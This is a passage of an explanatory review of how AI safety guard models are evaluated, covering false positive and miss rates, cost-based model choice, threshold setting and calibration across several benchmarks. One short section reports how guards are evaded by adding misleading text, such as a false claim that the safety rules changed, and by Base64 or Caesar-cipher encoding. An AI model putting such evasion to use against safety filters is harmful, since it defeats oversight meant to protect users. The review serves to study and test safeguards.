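| ToxicChat | 0.695 | 0.828 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.683 | 0.807 |
| Aegis | 0.908 | 0.763 |
| Aegis-2.0 | 0.858 | 0.821 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| HarmBench | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.856 | 0.851 |

Loose mode is much better on ToxicChat, the set of real prompts in which toxic text is rare, while strict mode is much better on Aegis. Alibaba's headline average of 0.893 uses the better mode's score on each dataset, but an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the correct labels. With one mode throughout, the average is 0.856 for strict and 0.862 for loose, both below PolyGuard's 0.870 on the same seven datasets.

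Settings only partly explain Qwen Guard's result on the 14-model benchmark. In loose mode, it had the same false positive rate as gpt-oss-safeguard, about 7%, but caught 46.8% of the unsafe prompts, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9%. Judged by the benchmark's labels, Qwen Guard is clearly the better of the two.

### Whether the ranks hold

Harsh and colleagues answer doubts about their labels by pointing out that the ranks stay stable when the label threshold changes and are consistent across the datasets.

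The first claim is true for the top of the ranking, where Qwen Guard, Nemotron and WildGuard have the three highest recalls at every label threshold. The order changes more further down, with PoliteGuard fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and tenth at 0.7. The stable top three rule out the objection that Qwen Guard leads only because the threshold was set at 0.5. But every version of the test still uses Perspective's scores to decide which texts in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic.

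The second claim is weaker. Qwen Guard has the highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts, BeaverTails and HarmBench, where it caught all 103 prompts. On StrongREJECT it ranks eleventh, with a recall of 55%. It missed 70 of the 154 forbidden requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard missed 26 and five other models missed none. This hardly affects the overall ranking, because StrongREJECT supplies fewer than 1 in 250 of the unsafe prompts. But a chatbot operator might care more about those requests than about thousands of rude sentences from the web.

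Neither check addresses over-flagging. A filter that flagged everything would also rank first at every label threshold and on every dataset.

### Benchmarks that report both errors

Two other benchmarks report false positive rates as well as misses. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and social media. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard.) They collected rules from over 150 policy documents and had language models with few safety restrictions write examples that broke each rule. To get safe examples, they had a model edit the harmful ones as little as possible while making their purpose harmless, for instance by turning a threat into a warning. The benchmark contains roughly equal numbers of harmful examples and harmless lookalikes.

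On social media posts, WildGuard had the highest recall, between 85% and 88% depending on the type of platform, but it also flagged about 42% of the harmless posts, averaged over six platforms. LLM Guard, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each post, had slightly lower recall, 78% to 83%, but flagged only about 27% of the harmless posts and had the highest F1. A ranking by recall would also put the smaller Granite Guardian above LLM Guard for all three types of platform, even though Granite Guardian flagged half of the harmless posts.

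Even F1 is a generous measure when harmful and harmless posts are so evenly mixed. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.667 and beat 13 of the 19 guards on each type of social platform. Flagging at random also scores fairly well. The smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged about 45% of both the harmful and the harmless posts, as random flagging would. Yet its average F1 across all fields was 0.485, compared with 0.423 for a version with eight times as many parameters. Kang and colleagues treat this as evidence that small guards can outperform large ones. On social media, however, the larger version caught about half of the harmful posts and flagged only about 7% of the harmless ones.

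Kang and colleagues conclude that guards generally limit false positives by letting more harmful content through. On social media, average precision was 70% and average recall 48%. Those averages include guards that flag almost nothing, such as the first MD-Judge, and others that flag too much, such as the smaller Granite Guardian.

Wu and colleagues reached mixed results with 18 guards on TRACE, where three language models voted on the labels. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had much higher false positive rates than miss rates. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, Nemotron and gpt-oss-safeguard had the reverse. Three guards appear in all three benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 mainly misses harm in each of them, but the main error of WildGuard and ShieldGemma 2B changes:

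| Guard | Harsh and colleagues | Kang and colleagues, social media | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Missed 26%, wrongly flagged 33% | Missed 12–15%, wrongly flagged about 42% | Mostly misses |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Missed 55%, wrongly flagged 12% | Missed about 97%, wrongly flagged under 1% | Mostly false positives |
| Llama Guard 4 | Missed 67%, wrongly flagged 11% | Missed 40–45%, wrongly flagged about 19% | Mostly misses |

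For ShieldGemma, the team's instructions may matter as much as the text, because the model accepts a policy with each request.

The results differ most for gpt-oss-safeguard. On TRACE's prompts, its F1 was 0.870, just below the 0.883 of the Qwen Guard that came first in the recall ranking and above WildGuard and Nemotron. Harsh and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.380.

The type of text explains much of the difference. TRACE's unsafe prompts are mostly requests for harmful help, including disguised ones. In the 14-model benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 83% of those in StrongREJECT, but only 20% of the unsafe texts in RealToxicityPrompts. gpt-oss-safeguard also missed 64% of the human-labelled unsafe examples in BeaverTails, so Perspective's labels do not fully explain the difference.

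The ranking also covers only prompts. WildGuard's F1 on TRACE was 0.864 for prompts but 0.699 for chatbots' final answers and 0.596 for the reasoning that some models write before they answer. An operator who wants to filter answers needs a separate test.

### Recall against people who try to evade the filter

Recall can also fall sharply when users add misleading text to a harmful message. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead the guards, such as a false claim that the safety rules had changed. On average across the eight fields, the larger Granite Guardian then let through 93% of the examples, LLM Guard 65% and WildGuard 20%.

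WildGuard did much worse on encoded prompts. Wu and colleagues included some written in Base64, which represents data as plain characters, and some in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. WildGuard caught none of the harmful ones.

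## Choosing a model by prevalence and cost

An operator who knows roughly how common harmful text is, and how much worse a miss is than a false positive, can calculate which of several filters does the least damage. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) makes this calculation for six general-purpose language models used as filters. It leaves out the option of running no filter, which does less damage than OLMo in every case where OLMo is the recommended model.

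### Thirteen models on the same texts

Hu took about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks, with about 200 from each. The benchmarks were BeaverTails, XSTest, ToxiGen, Aegis, WildGuard's prompts, ToxiChat and Ethics. ToxiChat (a different dataset from ToxicChat) contains dialogues labelled for offensiveness, and Ethics describes everyday actions that are morally acceptable or wrong. Each general model received the same instruction and had to choose option A (flag) or option B (do not flag).

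| Model | Kind | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reference | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Reference | 9.7% | 19.4% |
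| gpt-4.1-mini | Reference | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The guards' rates are averages over six benchmarks, excluding Ethics, which Hu considered outside the guards' purpose. The reference models are included for context, and Hu ran each only once.

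The relative cost of the two errors matters only when one model misses fewer toxic texts and the other raises fewer false alarms, as with OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B. Gemma made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, so it is the better filter whatever each error costs. Both OpenAI models also made fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo.

The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but only 21% of those in Aegis, where it flagged 41% of the harmless ones. An operator whose messages resemble just one benchmark should use that benchmark's rates.

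### Prompt wording and option order

Hu repeated the test for four general models on three benchmarks, first with a reworded instruction and then with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. Rewording changed which error was more common in one of the twelve model-benchmark pairs. Swapping the letters changed the more common error in four pairs, all involving Gemma or OLMo.

On WildGuard's prompts, the two models nearly traded places. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

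| | Original letters | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% |

An operator who chose OLMo for its few false alarms, but listed the options in the opposite order, would get a filter that flags almost a third of harmless prompts. Even when a model's more common type of error stayed the same, its rate often changed. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of XSTest's safe prompts with the original instruction, 49% with the reworded one and 33% with the letters swapped. Operators therefore need to test a general model with the exact prompt they intend to use.

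### Guard models and general models

All four guards had a lower false positive rate than the general models' average of 32.9%. But that average drops to about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B, and OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B both had lower false positive rates than the Aegis guard on the same six benchmarks.

The two guards with the fewest false alarms also missed the most harm. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has fourteen categories. WildGuard had the best balance between false alarms and missed harm, although its training data overlap with one of the benchmarks.

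*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 performed substantially worse than the general model Llama 4 on every part of a test using posts from the social network Bluesky. Fine-tuning on a fixed list of harms seems to have made Llama Guard 4 harder to steer towards Bluesky's own policy. Guards that accept a custom policy kept high recall but tended to flag too many posts. An operator whose rules differ from a guard's built-in categories may therefore be better off with a general model.

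### The cost formula

Suppose a share p of messages is harmful. The other 1 − p are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags some of these at a cost of 1 each. It also misses some of the harmful messages, each of which costs as much as the cost ratio. The average cost per message is therefore

R = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × cost ratio × miss rate

Among 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, Qwen2.5-32B would wrongly flag about 167 of the 900 harmless messages and miss 8.7 of the harmful ones. At a cost ratio of 5, its total cost is 167 + 5 × 8.7, or about 211, which is 0.211 per message. OLMo would wrongly flag 88 but miss 54, for a cost of 0.359 per message.

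Hu applied the formula to five prevalences and three cost ratios. These are the cheapest of the six general models:

| Cost ratio | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma |

The boundary between OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B is where their costs are equal. Qwen2.5-32B's false positive rate is 0.088 higher and its miss rate is 0.454 lower, so the two cost the same when

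(1 − p) × 0.088 = p × cost ratio × 0.454

which rearranges to

cost ratio × p / (1 − p) = 0.088 / 0.454 ≈ 0.194

OLMo's errors cost less overall than Qwen2.5-32B's when prevalence is below the break-even point, and more when it is above. The break-even prevalence is about 16% at a cost ratio of 1, 3.7% at a ratio of 5, and 1.9% at a ratio of 10.

### Flagging nothing and flagging everything

Hu's map leaves out two simple alternatives, flagging nothing and flagging everything. A filter that flags nothing misses all the harm, so its cost is p × cost ratio. A filter that flags everything wrongly flags every harmless message, so its cost is 1 − p. In six of the fifteen cases, one of these filters has a lower cost than the map's recommended model.

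| Prevalence | Cost ratio | Recommended model | Its cost | Cheaper alternative | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | OLMo | 0.102 | Flag nothing | 0.010 |
| 5% | 1 | OLMo | 0.120 | Flag nothing | 0.050 |
| 10% | 1 | OLMo | 0.142 | Flag nothing | 0.100 |
| 1% | 5 | OLMo | 0.124 | Flag nothing | 0.050 |
| 1% | 10 | OLMo | 0.151 | Flag nothing | 0.100 |
| 50% | 10 | Gemma | 0.511 | Flag everything | 0.500 |

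OLMo came first only in the first five rows. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises about 21 false positives for each harmful message it catches, so using it is worse than flagging nothing unless a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false positive. At that ratio, Qwen2.5-32B already has a lower cost than OLMo. OLMo beats flagging nothing only when the cost ratio times p / (1 − p) is above 0.214, and it beats Qwen2.5-32B only when the same quantity is below 0.194. Both conditions can't hold at once, so OLMo is never the lowest-cost option at any prevalence or cost ratio.

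Gemma's cost is 0.011 higher than the cost of flagging everything, a gap too small to matter. Hu measured Gemma's miss rate on about 700 harmful items, and a one-percentage-point change in that rate would change its cost by 0.05, several times the gap. At a cost ratio of 8 and the same prevalence, Gemma would have a lower cost than both Qwen2.5-32B and flagging everything.

Any filter can be checked in the same way. It beats flagging nothing if the cost ratio is higher than its number of false positives per catch:

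cost ratio > (false positive rate / recall) × (1 − p) / p

It beats flagging everything if the cost ratio is lower than the number of harmless messages it lets through for each miss:

cost ratio < ((1 − false positive rate) / miss rate) × (1 − p) / p

At a prevalence of 1%, the cost ratio has to lie within these limits:

| Model | Beats flagging nothing above | Beats flagging everything below |
|---|---|---|
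| gpt-4.1-mini | 7.5 | 375 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 926 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21 | 165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 195 |

Even a guard with balanced errors is not always worth running. At a prevalence of 1%, and with the error rates Wu and colleagues measured, PolyGuard would be worth running only if a miss were at least ten times as bad as a false positive.

Other fields make this comparison routinely. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, uses the same cost formula to test systems that recognise speakers' voices. It divides each system's cost by that of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever costs less, so a result above 1 means the system is worse than ignoring the audio. On this scale, OLMo would score about 10 at a prevalence of 1% and a cost ratio of 1. In medicine, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares tools for detecting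 opioid misuse with treating every patient and treating none, and counts a tool as useful only if it beats both.

Before comparing models, operators choosing a safety filter should likewise rule out any that does worse than flagging nothing or flagging everything at their own prevalence and cost ratio.

Hu's map also leaves out the reference models. Adding them and the two simple alternatives changes ten of the fifteen answers, and wrongly blocked messages become much less common in several of them:

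| Cost ratio | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag nothing | Flag nothing | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | Flag nothing | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Flag everything |

Qwen2.5-32B's place in the table is less certain than it appears. Hu ran the model only once, at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks, and therefore kept it out of the main ranking.

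### When the cost ratio is uncertain

The formula requires a cost ratio, and nobody has measured one for a filter in use. The closest attempt is a survey by Lammerts and colleagues in which people rated a fictional platform's decisions on hateful and harmless tweets. Lammerts and colleagues also used these ratings to choose between three hate speech classifiers that could pass uncertain tweets to a person. When they penalised errors without rewarding correct decisions, the least accurate classifier ranked first, with an accuracy of 84.5% against 85.3% for the other two.

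An operator may not need an exact cost ratio. At a prevalence of 5%, gpt-4.1-mini has the lowest cost for any ratio between about 1.4 and 14, so two managers who put the ratio at 3 and 10 would choose the same model. If the plausible range includes a break-even point, the operator can average over the range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) averages net benefit, which is the amount a filter saves compared with flagging nothing, measured in misses. The paper shows that this average is equivalent to a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are, restricted to the thresholds that the cost ratios imply.

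### Different cost ratios for different harms

A single cost ratio treats a missed insult and a missed death threat as equally bad. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted each item, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. In every country, severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest type to the worst, but countries differed on which types were worst.

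The survey results support using very different cost ratios for different harms, and perhaps for different countries. They do not show what those ratios should be, because the survey did not measure how bad respondents think it is to remove a harmless post.

With several categories of harmful messages, the operator multiplies each category's share of messages by its cost ratio and miss rate, then adds the results to the cost of false positives. Suppose 5% of a site's messages are hateful statements like those in ToxiGen and 5% are offensive remarks like those in ToxiChat. Half of the harmless messages resemble those in ToxiGen and the other half resemble those in ToxiChat, and the operator can only afford to run a small model.

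| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, average of both datasets | 8% | 20% |
| Miss rate, hateful statements | 28% | 2% |
| Miss rate, offensive remarks | 19% | 13% |
| Cost with a ratio of 5 for both | 0.190 | 0.218 |
| Cost with 9 for hateful statements and 1 for offensive remarks | 0.208 | 0.196 |

The average cost ratio is 5 in both cases, but the model with the lower cost changes from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma. Gemma catches almost all the hateful statements, which outweighs its extra false alarms when missing those statements counts for more. The difference in cost is small, and each rate comes from only about 100 items, so this is an illustration and not a recommendation of Gemma.

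### Who bears the false alarms

The formula also counts every false positive equally, whoever wrote the message. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% of ToxiGen's harmless statements about minority groups, compared with 6% of ToxiChat's harmless dialogues. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral both flagged a person's account of how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents. Hu does not break down the error rates by group or dialect, so an operator would have to measure whether these errors mostly affect one group.

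### Moving the threshold

The map treats each model's error rates as fixed, but according to Hu, they also depend on the decision threshold. In effect, each general model flags an item when it gives option A a probability above 50%. That threshold suits a cost ratio of 1 on a test set that is half harmful. At a prevalence of 1% and a cost ratio of 10, the correction for prevalence described earlier gives a right threshold of about 91% on the same scale.

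A high enough threshold flags nothing and a low enough one flags everything, so a filter with the best threshold for its traffic never has a higher error cost than either. OLMo therefore does worse than flagging nothing because its threshold is wrong for rare harm, and its scores may still be useful. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), who developed FlexGuard, built a benchmark to test how well filters adapt when an operator changes the required strictness.

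The probabilities need correcting first. The six general models' average confidence was 94%, but they were right only 74% of the time. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a constant chosen on labelled examples. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant was 9, which turns a probability of 99.9% into about 68%. Across the six models, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. gpt-5.4-mini can't be corrected this way because OpenAI's interface does not provide its probabilities.

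Temperature scaling does not change which items a model classifies with the lowest confidence, and models differ in how well low confidence predicts their errors. Hu measured this by setting aside the least confident half of the items for human review. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo, it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo was often confident when it was wrong.

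## Recall at a fixed false positive rate, and how to check it

When two filters run at their default thresholds, the one that flags more text usually has both the higher recall and the higher false positive rate. A comparison of their recall therefore depends partly on where each developer set the threshold. An evaluator can remove this effect by adjusting the thresholds until both filters have the same false positive rate, then comparing recall.

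To measure recall at a false positive rate of 1%, the evaluator sorts the harmless texts by score, sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it, and calculates the share of harmful texts that score above that threshold. With 2,000 harmless texts, the threshold goes just below the 20th-highest score. This measure suits an operator that can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, for example because it has a fixed number of reviewers.

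An operator who must catch a minimum share of harmful texts can instead fix recall and measure the false positive rate. For 95% recall, the operator sets the threshold so that 95% of harmful texts score above it, then calculates the share of harmless texts that also score above it.

### Reading the curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Recall at 1% false positives is the height of the curve at that rate. AUC, the area under the curve, is its average height over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, including many that no operator would accept.

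Two models can have the same AUC but very different recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested the general model Qwen2.5-32B as a safety filter, with and without written reasoning before its answer. Averaged over nine test sets, its AUC was 88.2% with reasoning and 87.9% without. The last two columns below are calculated for the version without reasoning, on a service where 1% of texts are harmful.

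| False positive rate | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.1% | 36.1% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% | 15% | 11 |
| 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% | 11% | 24 |
| 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 5% | 63 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 50% more toxic content without reasoning than with it, although its AUC was slightly higher with reasoning. At a false positive rate of 15%, the two versions had the same recall.

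The last column shows how far along the curve an operator should go. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3% adds about 11 false alarms for each extra catch, so an operator with a cost ratio of 10 should stay at 1%. An operator with a ratio of 20 should move to 3%, and one with a ratio of 30 should move to 5%. In general, the best point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1 − p) / (p × cost ratio), where p is the prevalence. When harm is rare, this slope is steep and the best point is usually near the left edge of the graph.

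Partial AUC measures only that part. It is the area under the curve up to a chosen false positive rate, divided by that rate, which gives the average recall over the range. Joining the points in the table with straight lines and stopping at a 5% false positive rate gives a partial AUC of about 37% with reasoning and 45% without.

Unlike a ROC curve, a precision-recall curve shows precision, the share of flags that are correct, at each level of recall. But the curve changes with prevalence. At a false positive rate of 15%, the model's precision would be 84% on a test set that is half harmful and 5% on the service in the table. An operator should therefore redraw a published precision-recall curve for its own prevalence before using it.

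### Filters that return only a label

A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has one fixed recall and one fixed false positive rate. Its operator can reduce false alarms only by ignoring some flags at random, which cuts recall in the same proportion. If such a guard has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%, the operator would have to ignore 15 of every 16 flags to bring the false positive rate down to 1%, and recall would fall to 5%. If the guard also returned useful scores, the operator could drop the least certain flags first and keep more of the correct ones.

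Many guards compute a score that isn't included in their output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so an operator who runs the model on its own machines can read the probability of "unsafe" directly. Chegini and colleagues did this by supplying the start of the model's answer, up to where the label goes, and comparing the probabilities of the two labels.

### What reasoning does to the scores

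Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a label, and their developers report that this improves accuracy and F1. Chegini and colleagues tested whether the gain holds at a low false positive rate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples that included written reasoning, then tested it on user prompts and chatbot answers.

At its default threshold, the guard with reasoning had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3%. Raising the threshold to bring the false positive rate down to 1% reduced recall to 13.8%. The same guard without reasoning had a recall of 40.0% at that false positive rate.

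The loss was much worse on some test sets than on others. These are results for the guard with reasoning:

| Test set | Default false positive rate | Default recall | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7% | 88.4% | 27.3% | 74.3% |
| WildGuard prompts | 7.9% | 88.3% | 23.7% | 72.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.8% | 95.2% | 19.0% | 55.0% |
| BeaverTails | 14.3% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 36.7% |
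| XSTest answers | 17.9% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

On the XSTest answers, ignoring flags at random to bring the false positive rate down to 1% would have left a recall of about 5%. Using a score threshold to reach the same rate left a recall of zero, because the harmless answers that the guard flagged had some of the highest scores.

This happens because reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. Without reasoning, many scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to have lower confidence. With it, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the guard was right or wrong. To avoid flagging a harmless text with a score of 0.99, an operator has to set the threshold above 0.99, and the guard then misses many harmful texts.

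The researchers observed this by stopping the model after each word of its reasoning and measuring the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over many false positives also rose steadily. Some rise was inevitable, since a text counts as a false positive only if its final probability is above 50%, but the average ended close to 100%, well above what that selection requires.

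Reasoning can still correct many errors at the default threshold. In one comparison, an untrained Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. This helps operators who use the default label, but for those who need very few false alarms, the model's most confident errors remain.

### How general the effect is

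The drop in recall from 40.0% to 13.8% is an extreme case. Chegini and colleagues also tested five general models without safety training, and averaged the scores from the two modes to see whether this would keep the advantages of both. All the figures are recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
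| Llama-3 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

All five models did worse with reasoning, but for two of them the gap was only about two percentage points. The researchers turned the larger Llama model into a guard. Training lowered its recall with reasoning by 15.7 points and raised its recall without reasoning by 8.2 points, so most of the guard's large gap came from training.

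Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked best on a different task, checking whether a chatbot's answer is supported by the documents it was given. On questions about Covid, at a 1% false positive rate, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the averaged scores. Reasoning helped on these questions because the model's false positive rate was already only 2.4% at the default threshold. On safety data, averaging did about as well as leaving reasoning out, so an operator who needs a low false positive rate gains little from it and still has to pay for the reasoning.

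Prompting QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped somewhat, raising its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Recall with reasoning was still generally lower than without it.

### Asking a model how confident it is

An operator who can't access a model's probabilities might ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared the two scores for QwQ-32B. Without reasoning, average recall at 1% false positives was 30.6% with the model's probabilities and 10.0% with its stated confidence. With reasoning, the figures were 16.8% and 15.5%. Recall from stated confidence was zero on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with reasoning.

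The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. The likely problem is that the model used too few different numbers. If it assigns maximum confidence to 3% of harmless texts, the operator can only flag all of those texts or none, so no threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%.

### Which error costs more

Chegini and colleagues treat false positives as the more serious error. They argue that blocking 10% of harmless queries would frustrate millions of users and drive some away, and that deployed filters often need a false positive rate below 1%. Harsh and colleagues, who ranked 14 guards by recall, assumed that false negatives are more serious.

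When harmful texts are rare, an operator can prefer a strict threshold even if they consider a miss worse than a false positive. If 1% of a service's texts are harmful, switching from the guard without reasoning, set to a 1% false positive rate, to the reasoning guard at its default threshold would add about 38 false positives for each extra harmful text caught. The stricter guard is therefore the better choice even for an operator who considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false positive. If half the texts were harmful, the switch would add only 0.4 false positives per extra catch, and the reasoning guard at its default threshold would be better for anyone who considers the two errors equally bad.

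### A guard that does not reason

A second comparison, from July 2026, supports the same conclusion. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) introduced ResponseGuard, a small guard that reads text and images and returns a probability without generating text. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a slightly larger guard that writes about 238 tokens (words or parts of words) before each label.

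ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per decision, and the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. The average F1 on chatbots' answers was 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard. On users' prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mainly because it did better on images.

The two guards differed far more in their scores than in F1. Almost all of the reasoning guard's scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a guard that caught 80% of harm at its default threshold would catch about 8%. Na gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard, and the two guards were built on different models, so this comparison, unlike the Apple study, does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

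A guard this fast can check an answer after every sentence while the chatbot is still writing. At a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless answer of ten sentences would have a 9.6% chance of being stopped. The operator should therefore fix the false positive rate for whole answers rather than single checks.

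### What calibration can and cannot fix

ResponseGuard's scores were also fairly well calibrated. Na measured this with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with how often its predictions were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 60% of predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling, the method Hu used on general models, reduced it to 1.5%.

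A low ECE does not make a filter useful. On a site where 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message a 1% chance of being harmful has an ECE of zero but cannot separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

Temperature scaling also leaves recall at a fixed false positive rate unchanged. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by 3, for example, turns scores of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9 into about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.68. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts changes too, but the order of the scores doesn't, so the filter flags the same harmful and harmless texts as before.

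Scaling can therefore make a reasoning guard's extreme scores look more moderate, but it can't restore the guard's lost recall. It lets an operator who knows the cost ratio calculate the threshold from it, if the scores are also corrected for prevalence. Scaling can affect the ranking only when an operator combines scores, for instance by averaging two guards that were corrected separately.

### Setting a threshold

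An operator needs messages from its own traffic to set a threshold. The usual method is to randomly sample recent messages, have people label them, and keep them apart from any data used to train or choose the filter. The harmful examples must not come only from messages that the current filter flagged, because that would leave out the harm the filter misses.

An operator who wants a guarantee, not just the sample's estimate, can use conformal risk control to limit the average miss rate. Suppose the sample contains 99 harmful messages and the operator wants to miss at most 5%. The operator sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, which misses the four messages below it. If the next harmful message comes from the same kind of traffic, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is missed only if it lands in the lowest five, so the chance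 of a miss is 5%. In general, with n harmful messages in the sample, the threshold may miss k of them as long as (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the target.

This guarantee is an average over many samples, and an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that misses more than 5%. To be 95% confident about one particular threshold, an operator needs more examples. If a filter's true miss rate were 5%, its chance of catching all of 60 harmful messages would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. An operator whose filter catches all 60 can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 5%. Showing the same limit takes 93 messages if the filter misses one, and 124 if it misses two. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 messages with no misses.

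Those counts include only harmful messages. At a prevalence of 1%, an operator would have to label about 6,000 random messages to find 60 harmful ones.

The Neyman-Pearson approach limits false positives instead. The operator sets a maximum false positive rate, such as 1%, and a maximum chance of exceeding it, such as 5%, then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies both. To meet the second limit, the classifier must flag less than 1% of the harmless messages in the test sample. It can flag at most 4 in a sample of 1,000, where 1% would be 10, and about 83 in a sample of 10,000, where 1% would be 100. Harmless messages are plentiful, so this limit is usually much easier to establish than one on misses.

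Limiting one error rate does not limit the other. Even at a false positive rate of 15%, none of the five general models in the Apple study caught more than about 78% of harmful texts on average. To miss at most 5% of harmful texts with one of these models, an operator would have to accept a false positive rate well above 15%.

### When the traffic changes

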